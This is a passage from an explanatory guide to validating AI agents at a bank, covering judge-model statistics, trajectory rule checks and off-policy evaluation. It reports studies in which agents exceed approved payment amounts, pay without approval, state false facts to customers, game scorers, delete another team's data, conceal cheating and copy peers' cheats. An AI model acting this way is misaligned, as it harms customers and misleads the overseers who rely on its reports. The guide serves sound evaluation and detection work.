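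A bank has to measure the judge's specificity from human labels. If experts label 300 randomly chosen memos, about 288 will be sound, and the standard error of a measured specificity of 97% is √(0.97 × 0.03 ÷ 288), or 1 percentage point. The 95% interval runs from about 95% to 99%, which covers almost the whole range of specificities in the table.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. Write p for the flagged rate among n memos, θ for the corrected rate, q₁ for sensitivity measured on m₁ faulty memos and q₀ for specificity measured on m₀ sound ones. Then

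variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

For the 10,000 memos and 300 labels, this correction gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Estimating the share of faulty memos from the 300 labels alone gives a standard error of 1.1 points, so the bank would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

Lee and colleagues found the same in practice. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None of the judges produced a corrected estimate with lower variance than human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to make the correction worthwhile.

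Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examines how a smaller divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, magnifies errors in the numerator. Dividing by 0.77 magnifies an error 1.3 times, while dividing by 0.2 magnifies it five times. Fiedler also found that the divisor depends on which model's answers the judge is grading. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had a divisor of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. The interval around 0.09 included 0, the value for a judge that is only guessing.

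Reusing a judge's error rates from one system on another is therefore risky. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, it led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A bank could make a similar mistake when it replaces its memo system. Suppose the judge flags 6% of the memos from each system, but its specificity is 97% on the old memos and 95% on the new ones. A bank that reuses the old error rates will conclude that nothing has changed, although the true fault rate has fallen from 3.9% to 1.3%.

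### Prediction-powered inference

A different method uses the labels to estimate the gap between human and judge grades directly. Angelopoulos and co-authors named it prediction-powered inference in 2023. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe how it works with judge models. The estimate is

judge's average on the unlabelled memos + average of (human grade − judge grade) on the labelled memos

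Suppose the experts find faults in 12 of 300 randomly chosen memos, or 4%. The judge flagged 21 of those 300, or 7%, and 6% of the rest. Its rate on the labelled sample was 3 points higher than the experts', so we subtract 3 points from its 6% rate on the rest and estimate that 3% of memos are faulty. This is lower than the experts' 4% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more faulty memos than usual.

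With n labelled and N unlabelled memos, the variance of this estimate is

Var(judge) ÷ N + Var(human − judge) ÷ n

The first term is small when the judge grades thousands of memos. The second term depends on how closely the judge and human grades agree on individual memos. If the grades agree poorly, the estimate can be worse than the human average alone. A refined version avoids this by applying only part of the adjustment, with a weight that depends on how strongly the two sets of grades are related. In the example, the best weight is about one half, so the estimate becomes 3.5%.

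With the best weight, the variance is

Var(human) ÷ n × [ 1 − ρ² ÷ (1 + n/N) ]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge grades. If N is much larger than n, the n labels are worth n ÷ (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. This is their effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.7, for example, 300 labels are worth 300 ÷ 0.51, or about 590.

| Correlation between judge and human | Value of 300 labels |
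|---|---|
| 0.3 | 330 |
| 0.5 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 590 |
| 0.8 | 830 |
| 0.9 | 1,580 |

The weight matters even at a correlation of 0.7. If the judge and the experts flag the same share of memos, applying the full adjustment makes the 300 labels equivalent to only 500.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. But Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true fault rate differs between the labelled memos and the rest. Suppose the bank labelled memos from an earlier period, when 10% were faulty. With the same sensitivity and specificity as now, the judge would have flagged 10.7% of them, so the unweighted method subtracts 0.7 points from the judge's current rate. If the judge now flags 6%, the estimate is 5.3%, although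 the true rate is 3.9%. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 3.9%, as long as the judge's error rates have not changed. A bank can avoid this bias by labelling a new random sample of memos each period.

### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that when a new system is at least as good as the model grading it, the judge can help at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels would. Their proof assumes that experts label a random sample, that every grade is a pass or a fail, and that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time but no more often than the system under test is right. Under these assumptions, the squared correlation between judge and human grades cannot exceed 0.5, which gives the limit. They also proved that no other unbiased estimate from the same data can have a lower variance than prediction-powered inference with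 the best weight, so a better formula would not raise the limit.

The credit memos show why the limit arises. If 40 of 1,000 memos are faulty, the memo system is right 96% of the time, and a judge that is no more accurate makes at least 40 grading mistakes. These mistakes do the least harm if the judge catches all 40 faulty memos and wrongly flags 40 sound ones. Half of its flags are then false, the squared correlation is 0.48, and 300 labels are worth about 575. If it instead misses 20 faulty memos and wrongly flags 20 sound ones, the squared correlation is 0.23 and the labels are worth about 390.

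The limit restricts the Rogan-Gladen correction more severely. With a large random sample of labels, Lee and colleagues' condition for the correction to beat human labels alone is equivalent to a squared correlation above 0.5. Under the limit, a judge that is no better than the system it grades can never meet that condition.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge can agree with experts 97% of the time and still overstate or understate a system's score by as much as 3 points. It could therefore rank two systems in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 6 points apart.

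In their experiments with exam questions and chatbot answers, the gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. In the earlier studies they reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50%.

The limit does not apply if grading is much easier than the task. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half the system's error rate could cut the number of labels needed to as little as a quarter. Checking a revenue figure against a filing is easier than writing a credit memo, so a judge may save many labels there. But deciding whether the memo emphasised the right risks is probably about as hard as choosing them.

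### Choosing which memos to label

The proof assumes a random sample, so a bank can also do better than the limit by choosing which memos the experts label. In the example with 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, about 52% of flagged memos are faulty, compared with 0.8% of the others. A random sample of 300 would include only about 18 flagged memos. Suppose the experts instead label 78 flagged memos and 222 others, and the bank weights the two results by each group's share of all memos. This reduces the standard error to 0.7 points, equivalent to labelling more than 800 memos at random. The next table compares the methods for 10,000 memos and 300 labels.

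| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.4 |
| Human labels alone | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, full adjustment | 1.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 0.9 |
| Extra labels for flagged memos | 0.7 |

The last figure is optimistic because it assumes the bank already knows how many faults the judge misses. The 222 unflagged memos would contain only about two faulty ones, and each would move the estimate by 0.4 points.

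Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on existing sets of human labels. They sorted answers into ten groups by judge score, sampled from each group in proportion to its size and averaged the human labels. Adding the best fixed prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5%. Giving some groups extra labels reduced it more in some datasets. In others it increased the error, because the judge was confident about answers on which human grades varied widely.

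They recommend proportional sampling as the starting point. For the credit memos, this means labelling 18 flagged memos and 282 others, which gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, the same as prediction-powered inference with the best weight. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) offers a way to plan, before a study starts, how many human and judge grades to collect. It allocates more human grades to the types of output on which the judge predicts human grades poorly.

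### Using several judges instead of experts

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers have tried to do without them. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates the error rates of several imperfect graders from the pattern of agreement among them. If three graders make independent mistakes, they will seldom all make the same one, so frequent agreement suggests they are accurate. The method allows some cases to be harder than others, but it assumes the graders' errors are otherwise unrelated.

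That assumption is doubtful for language models, which developers often train on similar text. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models judge whether one statement follows from or explains another. They treated human disagreement as something to reproduce, and compared the spread of the models' answers with that of many people's answers. The whole panel matched the human spread about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would. Many of the models made the same mistakes, and the researchers estimated by extrapolation that an unlimited number of similar judges would raise the figure to no more than four.

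## Correct results reached by wrong actions

Agents often produce a result that a program can check, such as an account balance, a closed ticket or software that passes its tests. Suppose a customer disputes a $60 fee and an agent refunds it. The bank can compare the new balance with the correct one to the cent, without experts or a judge model. But the balance would be the same even if the agent had issued the refund without the required approval or sent the customer's details to the wrong address.

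An agent can also behave correctly and leave a result that looks wrong. If the bank needs a signed form before it can refund the fee, the agent should request the form and wait. The ticket is still open and the balance unchanged at the end of the day, so a check of either would record a failure. To tell these cases apart, a validator needs the trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, what it did and what followed in one run.

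### Fifty tasks at two simulated banks

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) examined both the results and the conduct of AI agents on 50 banking tasks, such as paying off loans, releasing payments to suppliers and dividing assets between partners. In 25 tasks the agent received a single assignment, and in the other 25 it worked with a simulated bank manager, a language model that could supply information, approve payments and change instructions partway through. Four models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol) attempted each task eight times, making 1,600 attempts in all.

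Programs checked the recorded actions and the final state of the accounts. A judge model, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded what the programs could not, such as whether a letter described a pending step as finished. An attempt that failed a mandatory requirement scored zero. The agents earned a full pass, which meant meeting every requirement, in 41% of attempts.

A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with the first on about 97% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.86 for single-turn tasks and 0.88 for multi-turn ones. However, both judges were among the models under test, and in 780 of the 800 multi-turn attempts they received a shortened record. The findings on payments and approvals come mainly from recorded transactions, so they should depend less on the judges.

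Agents often made the right decision and then left the work unfinished. In the single-turn tasks, the main decision was acceptable in 574 of 800 attempts, but in 173 of those (30%) the agent did not complete the required actions. This also happened in a multi-turn task where the agent had to hold some funds and then arrange for someone to verify the recipient. GPT-6.1 Sol arranged the verification in all eight attempts, but the other three models did so in only four of their 24 combined attempts.

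In another task, a business customer was due credits for two returns, less processing fees of $137.80 and $206.40. The agent could either subtract the fees from the credits or charge them to the account, but in 27 of 32 attempts it did both, collecting the fees twice. In 23 of those attempts, the customer received $14,597.89 instead of $14,942.09.

Rupawalla also audited approvals in nine multi-turn tasks. Of the 255 attempts in which the agent carried out the action that needed approval, 41 broke the rules. The agent had no prior approval in 31 of these, exceeded the approved amount in five, and paid slightly less in five. Gemini broke the rules in 17 of 64 attempts and Grok in none of 67. In one attempt, Gemini saw that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800 anyway, although the manager had authorised only $43,650. In another attempt at the same task, it waited for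 approval and then transferred the same amount.

### What a check of the total would miss

One of the single-turn tasks asked the agent to divide $59,275 of assets among three partners. Of this, $40,000 was cash in the bank and $19,000 was securities that the partners had already received. The last $275 was an unpaid debt assigned to one partner, Ava. Each partner's cash payment is their share of the total, minus the assets they already have. For Ava, this is

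0.40 × 59,275 − 7,000 − 275 = $16,435

In 15 of the 32 attempts, the agent appears to have left the $275 out of the calculation, which produced the payments in the fourth column.

| Partner | Share | Correct payment | Payment without the $275 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | 40% | $16,435.00 | $16,600.00 | +$165.00 |
| Ben | 35% | $13,546.25 | $13,450.00 | −$96.25 |
| Cora | 25% | $10,018.75 | $9,950.00 | −$68.75 |
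| Total | 100% | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 | $0.00 |

All 32 attempts paid out exactly $40,000, so a check of the total would have passed every one, even though nearly half paid all three partners the wrong amount.

The double fees left the customer with the wrong amount, so a balance check would have done better on them, but only if it included the separate fee charges. In the 23 attempts that left the customer short, the credits alone added up to $14,942.09, the exact amount the customer should have received after fees.

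In 31 of 32 attempts at an equipment loan task, the agent overwrote a review note, erasing the note's statement that the supporting documents were already attached. No check of balances could have found this damage to the records.

Even checking every individual balance may not reveal a wrong action. In a task about the sale of a truck, $10,105.91 remained after the agent had repaid the truck loan and the interest on the customer's credit line. The customer wanted to keep part of it for payroll and put the rest towards the credit line, but had not said how much to keep. In one run, Grok asked, learned that the amount was $6,000 and divided the money accordingly. In another, it noted that nobody had given an amount and put everything in the customer's operating account. Rupawalla tested the grader with a run that guessed $6,000 without asking. The run failed, as intended, even though every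 balance would have been correct.

These banks are simulated, and with only 25 tasks in each setting, the intervals around the models' pass rates are wide. The frequencies may be quite different at a real bank, but the partner payments and the truck sale show how a correct balance can hide an error there too.

### Spreadsheets and software that pass their checks

Analysts build spreadsheets to value companies, and these should recalculate when someone changes an assumption such as the growth rate. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), finance experts graded spreadsheets that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and human professionals made for ten such tasks. Both AI systems often entered fixed values where formulas belonged. These sheets looked complete, but changing an assumption would not have updated the results.

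They also found balance sheets that balanced only because the agent had invented a value. Assets must equal liabilities plus equity, so analysts usually include a cell that calculates the difference. If assets are 500 and the other side adds up to 480, the agent should look for the missing 20. If it instead enters a made-up 20 under "other liabilities", the cell will still show zero. In one spreadsheet, the agent used about 88 hidden rows of white text to imitate a standard data table.

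The experts gave the human spreadsheets an average of 77.2%, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 and 61.8% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6's spreadsheets were less useful than its average suggests, because six of the ten would have been quicker to rebuild than to repair, compared with two for GPT-5.4 and one for the humans. Giving a judge model a detailed list of criteria raised its correlation with the experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62, but it still consistently overrated the AI-made spreadsheets.

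Software can be checked more strictly, because developers write tests that run the code and compare its behaviour with what they expect. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether code that passes such tests is good enough to use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. The four that passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of repairs on average, mostly because they lacked adequate tests of their own, proper documentation or correct formatting. Four is a very small sample, though. Even if half of all test-passing submissions were acceptable, there would be a 6% chance that none of these four was.

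A larger study by METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without being told which changes were written by humans. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so their decisions are not a reliable ground truth either. METR adjusted for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

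After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke other parts of the software or did not fix the problem. The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of rejecting a valid solution, which happened for only one of the 27 problems covered by a small sample of failed changes. METR notes that the agents had a single attempt with no feedback, and the newest model tested dates from 2025, so current agents may do better.

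### Why scoring by result encourages shortcuts

The agents in the cases so far may simply have made mistakes, but agents also take shortcuts that satisfy a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. One cause is reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If the reward depends only on the result, training reinforces a successful shortcut as much as doing the work. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent this.

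Selecting agents by their results has a similar effect. Suppose agent A solves 40% of tasks honestly and never cheats. Agent B solves 30% when it works honestly, but in 20% of runs it takes a shortcut that passes 90% of the time. Its pass rate is

0.80 × 30% + 0.20 × 90% = 42%

A bank that compares pass rates will choose B, although B solves only 24% of tasks honestly and 43% of its passes come from cheating.

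*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited the runs of 22 models on security exercises and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to cheat.

The rates vary greatly between models. The security company Gray Swan, which began publishing measurements in December 2026, runs agents through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using, which a check of the free space would not have caught.

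According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, and that the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model with an 8% rate could be cheating occasionally in every scenario, or in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23. In the second case, a bank whose work resembles those two scenarios would see cheating far more often than 8% of the time.

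The UK's AI Security Institute defines cheating differently, as an action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited, taken to achieve the task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model the institute tested on security tasks sometimes tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. The institute's rates can't be compared with Gray Swan's because both the definitions and the tasks differ. When asked afterwards, the models often did not disclose the cheating, so a validator should rely on the log of an agent's actions instead of the agent's account.

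Agents that share their work can also copy each other's shortcuts. In one set of experiments in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If a bank's agents share a record of their work, 100 of their runs may therefore have a much smaller effective sample size than 100 independent runs.

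### Checking the trajectory

The main substitute for scoring by result is to check the trajectory against rules of conduct. The bank's systems log every action with its time, its details and the response. The validator writes each rule as a condition on this log, and a program or a judge model looks for violations. For example, a payment is authorised if the log contains an approval that

- covers the same action and account,
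- states the same amount, and
- has an earlier time than the payment.

The next table lists four kinds of rule, each with a Bank-World run that breaks it. Rupawalla constructed the second run to test the grader, and the agents produced the others.

| What the rule covers | Example of a rule | Run that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Approval comes before payment | The agent transfers $51,800 when the manager has authorised $43,650 |
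| Order of steps | The bank records how much a customer may borrow before it lends | The agent lends the money and enters the correct certificate afterwards |
| Evidence | Statements to customers match the records | The agent writes that the bank has given up its claim on a truck, but has only requested this |
| Completion | Held funds lead to a check of the recipient | The agent holds the funds and stops |

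Programs can check permissions and the order of steps by comparing times and amounts. Checking statements to customers usually requires a judge model. Rupawalla built a test run containing a false statement that the truck's title had been signed and shipped. The run passed every programmed check, and only the judge model caught the false statement.

Judge models can also look for shortcuts. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a judge was very good at detecting unambiguous cases of cheating on programming tasks, and that adding hidden tests helped little. But *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both judges and human reviewers can be unreliable. It instead builds shortcuts into the test tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. Similarly, a bank could give an agent a test version of its payment tool that accepts transfers without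 approval, and record every such transfer. This method detects only the shortcuts that the tester included.

Rules about evidence are hard to write because an agent can retrieve a fact and then fail to use it. A rule might require the agent to open the record of the $275 debt before paying the partners. In at least one of the failed runs, Grok read that record and noted that the debt belonged to Ava, but left it out of the calculation. The log can prove that the agent opened the record, but the validator has to recompute the payments to check whether the agent used it correctly.

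For the same reason, the result still needs to be checked when the system acts correctly. In one loan task, Grok obtained the missing instructions in all eight attempts but calculated the wrong amount each time.

### When the rules reject good work

Someone has to write the rules before the agent runs, and small differences in wording can change the findings. In five of the 41 attempts that broke approval rules, GPT-6.1 Sol paid off the truck loan with the correct amount, $33,953.34, but the manager had approved $33,973.81, $20.47 more. Rupawalla required the payment to match the approved amount exactly, while many banks might reasonably treat an approval as a maximum. The next table compares the two rules.

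| Model | Breaches if the amount must match | Breaches if approval is a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 27% | 27% |
| Sol | 21% | 13% |
| Opus | 18% | 18% |
| Grok | 0% | 0% |

Sol breaks the rules more often than Opus in the first case and less often in the second, even though neither agent's actions changed.

Rules can also reject a valid method that their author did not think of. In an early run of a refund task, Gemini posted credits of $121 and $83 instead of one credit of $204, because it reasoned that the evaluator would look for two deposits. Both methods are correct, but a rule that required two deposits would fail an agent that posted one. OpenAI describes the same problem in coding tests. Developers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests can reject other solutions that work.

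If the rule is vague, it may be unclear whether the agent broke it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a chess game would test "your ability", and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. This may not be cheating, since a model trained to use tools could count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added a definition that limited ability to the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of five attempts.

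Adding rules makes false alarms more common. Suppose a bank has 20 rules, each of which wrongly rejects 1% of valid runs. If these errors are independent, a valid run has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of failing at least one rule. If 5% of runs break a rule and the checks catch them all, only about 22% of the rejected runs are real breaches. Staff would have to review the rest by hand, and might start to ignore the alarms.

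Rules that only forbid things have the opposite weakness, because an agent that does nothing never breaks them. Rupawalla checked what an idle agent could score. The mandatory requirements reduced its score to zero in 45 of the 50 tasks. In one of the other five, it could have scored up to 0.90 out of 1 if the judge had been lenient on everything else.

A bank can test its rules before relying on them by running them on trajectories whose correct verdict it already knows. Rupawalla made 141 altered runs with faults such as a late approval, a missing email or a payment wrong by one cent. The alteration caused a new check to fail in 120 of them. In most of the others, the simulator had blocked a duplicate action or the run still contained other evidence that met the requirement. The study included far fewer valid alternatives, so it provides less evidence about how often the rules reject good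 work. A bank could measure this by having several experienced employees do the same task in their own way and counting how many of their runs the rules reject.

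## Estimating from old records what another agent would have done

Banks often replace their agents and would like to know in advance whether a new one will do better. Suppose a bank has 10,000 trajectories from an agent that handles fee complaints. In one of them, the agent refused to refund $60 and the customer closed the account. The new agent would have given the refund, and the customer might then have stayed or might have left anyway. The bank can't tell which from the log, because it saw only what followed the refusal.

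Counterfactual evaluation estimates what would have happened if the bank had used a different system, or none. Market prices make this easy in a value-at-risk backtest, but there is no comparable data on how a customer would have replied to a different system.

### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders have the same problem with credit-scoring models. They never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so they test a new model on people whom an earlier model rated as safe.

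Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain. Monedo approved 39,579 applications and rejected 18,047 in the usual way, and it approved another 1,967 at random. Borrowers defaulted, meaning that they fell behind for at least three months in a row, on 39% of the loans approved in the usual way and 66% of those approved at random. Monedo's rejection of riskier applicants can't explain the whole gap. Even if it had approved every applicant it rejected and all of them had defaulted, the default rate for applications handled in the usual way would have been only 58%. The samples must also differ in some other way, perhaps in when Monedo made the loans.

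Kozodoi and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation where they knew every applicant's outcome. When they tested a scoring model only on accepted applicants, about 1.4% of the loans it would approve appeared to be bad, compared with 21% on a representative sample. Estimating the missing outcomes of rejected applicants reduced the typical error of this kind of test from 20 percentage points to 9. Using such estimates to build scoring models improved the models only modestly.

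These estimates are most reliable if the lender based its decisions only on information it recorded. If a loan officer turned people down for unrecorded reasons, the rejected applicants will differ from accepted ones who look identical on file. This is less of a problem for agents, since a complete trajectory contains all the input the model received.

Agents are harder to evaluate in other respects. A lender makes one decision with two options, while an agent makes a series of decisions, and each action changes what it sees next. Suppose the old agent issued a refund at step 2, where the new one would have asked for a receipt. The customer's next message in the log replies to the refund, so the log from step 3 onwards doesn't show how the conversation would have gone with the new agent.

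### Weighting the old records

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one policy to estimate how well another would have performed. A policy is the rule that sets how likely each action is in each situation, and here it is usually a model with its prompt and tools. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce.

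Suppose the old agent received 1,000 similar complaints. It refunded 800 and passed 200 to staff, with no pattern in which it chose. Of the refunded complaints, 480 (60%) ended well, as did 180 (90%) of those passed to staff. The new agent would refund 30% and pass on 70%. Each refund therefore gets a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375, and each complaint passed to staff gets 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. The new agent's estimated success rate is

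(480 × 0.375 + 180 × 3.5) ÷ 1,000 = 81%

compared with 66% for the old agent.

For runs with several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. With n runs, where Rᵢ is the result of run i, the estimate is

V = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ, with wᵢ = Π π_new(aₜ | hₜ) ÷ π_old(aₜ | hₜ)

Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything the agent had seen by then, and π is the probability a policy assigns to the action. The probabilities of the customer's responses cancel out of the formula because, after the same history and action, a customer is equally likely to respond in a given way whichever agent is acting. The bank can therefore estimate the new agent's results without a model of its customers.

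The cost is a loss of information, because a few records with large weights dominate the average. The effective sample size is

(Σ wᵢ)² ÷ Σ wᵢ²

In the example it is 1,000² ÷ (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²), or about 390. The bank learns about as much from the 1,000 records as it would from 390 cases handled by the new agent.

### How long runs use up the data

The loss grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose the old and new agents are fairly similar, and the logarithm of the ratio at each step has a variance of 0.1. Its standard deviation is then 0.32, so on a typical step the new agent is between 27% less likely and 37% more likely than the old one to take the recorded action.

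If the steps are independent, the variances add up, so over 50 steps the logarithm of the weight has a variance of 5. This logarithm is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is roughly normal, and the weight is roughly log-normal. For a log-normal weight whose logarithm has variance s², the effective sample size is about n ÷ e^(s²), where n is the number of records. With 10,000 records, this is 10,000 ÷ e⁵, or about 67.

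| Steps per run | Variance of the log weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9,050 |
| 10 | 1 | 3,680 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,350 |
| 50 | 5 | 67 |
| 100 | 10 | less than 1 |

To get the equivalent of 1,000 runs of the new agent, the bank would need about 148,000 records at 50 steps and 22 million at 100 steps. The bank may also fail to notice the problem, because the largest weights are so rare that its sample may contain none of them, and the effective sample size it calculates will then be too high.

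Real agents can differ much more than this. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on four kinds of task, with runs of up to 30 steps. The logarithms of the weights reached magnitudes of 18 to 35, depending on the task, so the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n keeps the estimate within the range of the observed results, but a single record can then determine almost all of it.

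Even one long answer can cause the collapse, because a language model chooses it word by word. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) collected one model's answers to 4,961 prompts and used them to evaluate other models. For the same model with different standing instructions, the effective sample size was 0.6% of the records, or about 30 answers. For a larger model, it was 0.7%. For an exact copy of the original model, every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but it was 26%, which suggests that the recorded probabilities were unreliable.

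Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The estimates still ranked pairs of systems correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Smoothing makes the weights more equal, but it can't add the kinds of answers the old system rarely wrote. For every system except the copy, only 19% to 49% of the old answers were typical of the system being evaluated. A high effective sample size is therefore not enough reason for a bank to accept such an estimate.

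### Adding a prediction

The doubly robust estimator combines importance sampling with a model that predicts results. It starts from the predicted results of the new policy's actions and corrects them using the prediction errors on the old records:

V = (1/n) × Σ [ g(xᵢ) + wᵢ × (Rᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

In this one-step version, q(x, a) is the predicted result of action a in case x, and g(x) is the average of q over the actions the new policy might take. Prediction-powered inference has the same structure, with a judge model supplying the predictions, but it gives every labelled record equal weight.

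Suppose a crude model predicts a 70% success rate for every complaint, whatever the agent does. The predicted rate for the new agent is then 70%. Refunds did 10 points worse than predicted and complaints passed to staff did 20 points better, so the correction is

(800 × 0.375 × (−0.10) + 200 × 3.5 × 0.20) ÷ 1,000 = +11 points

The estimate is again 81%, although the predictions were wrong for both actions. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged zero for each action, so wrong weights would not have skewed the estimate. The method gets its name because the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the action probabilities are right. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that lenders can't apply the method directly, because a rejected application has no result to compare with a prediction.

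With long runs or long texts, the correction fails for the same reason as importance sampling. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) prove in *OTROPE* that when nearly all the weights are close to zero, the correction almost vanishes and leaves the prediction errors in place. The rare large weight then makes the estimate jump. Liu and colleagues obtained doubly robust estimates as large as 6 × 10²⁰ on a question-answering task with scores from 0 to 1.

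### Actions that the old agent never took

Both methods require overlap, which means the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. In symbols, π_old(a | h) must be above zero wherever π_new(a | h) is. If the old agent never passed complaints to staff, reweighting its records cannot show what would have happened if it had.

Free text meets this condition in theory but not in practice. A language model usually gives almost any sequence of words some probability, but that probability can be extremely small. If it gives each word of a 100-word reply a probability of one half, the exact reply has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Two replies with the same meaning count as different actions if a single word differs. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) states that missing overlap biases the estimates, while weak overlap inflates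 the variance of weighting methods and forces prediction methods to extrapolate.

A bank can still use its records to calculate a range for the new agent's success rate. Suppose each agent always acts the same way in the same situation, and the new agent would have done exactly what the old one did in 40% of cases. If 80% of those cases succeeded, they contribute 0.40 × 80% = 32 percentage points to the new agent's success rate. Its results in the other 60% of cases are unknown and might be all failures or all successes, so its overall success rate lies between 32% and 92%.

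| Share of cases that match | Lowest possible success rate | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 92% |
| 70% | 56% | 86% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |
| 95% | 76% | 81% |

More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, because their width is the share of cases that don't match. If the old agent succeeded 75% of the time, the share that match would have to exceed about 94% for the bank to be sure the new agent was better. Long runs rarely match that often. An agent that chooses the recorded action 98% of the time at each step would match only 36% of complete 50-step runs.

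Statisticians call this approach partial identification, and *DOLCE* (2025) traces it to work by Manski in 1990 and by Balke and Pearl in 1997. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) narrows the range by assuming that similar cases have similar results. Suppose the recorded cases most similar to the unmatched 60% succeeded 70% of the time, and the bank assumes that the success rate for the unmatched cases would differ by at most 15 percentage points. The range then shrinks to between 65% and 83%. The records can't confirm the 15-point limit, so a validator should check how the conclusion changes if the limit is 30.

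### Replaying a record with a different model

Some developers skip these calculations and replay the record. They take one model's logged run, substitute another model's recorded output and assume that everything else would have stayed the same. This is common when testing routers, which send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. Replaying works for single questions, because the question doesn't depend on which model answers.

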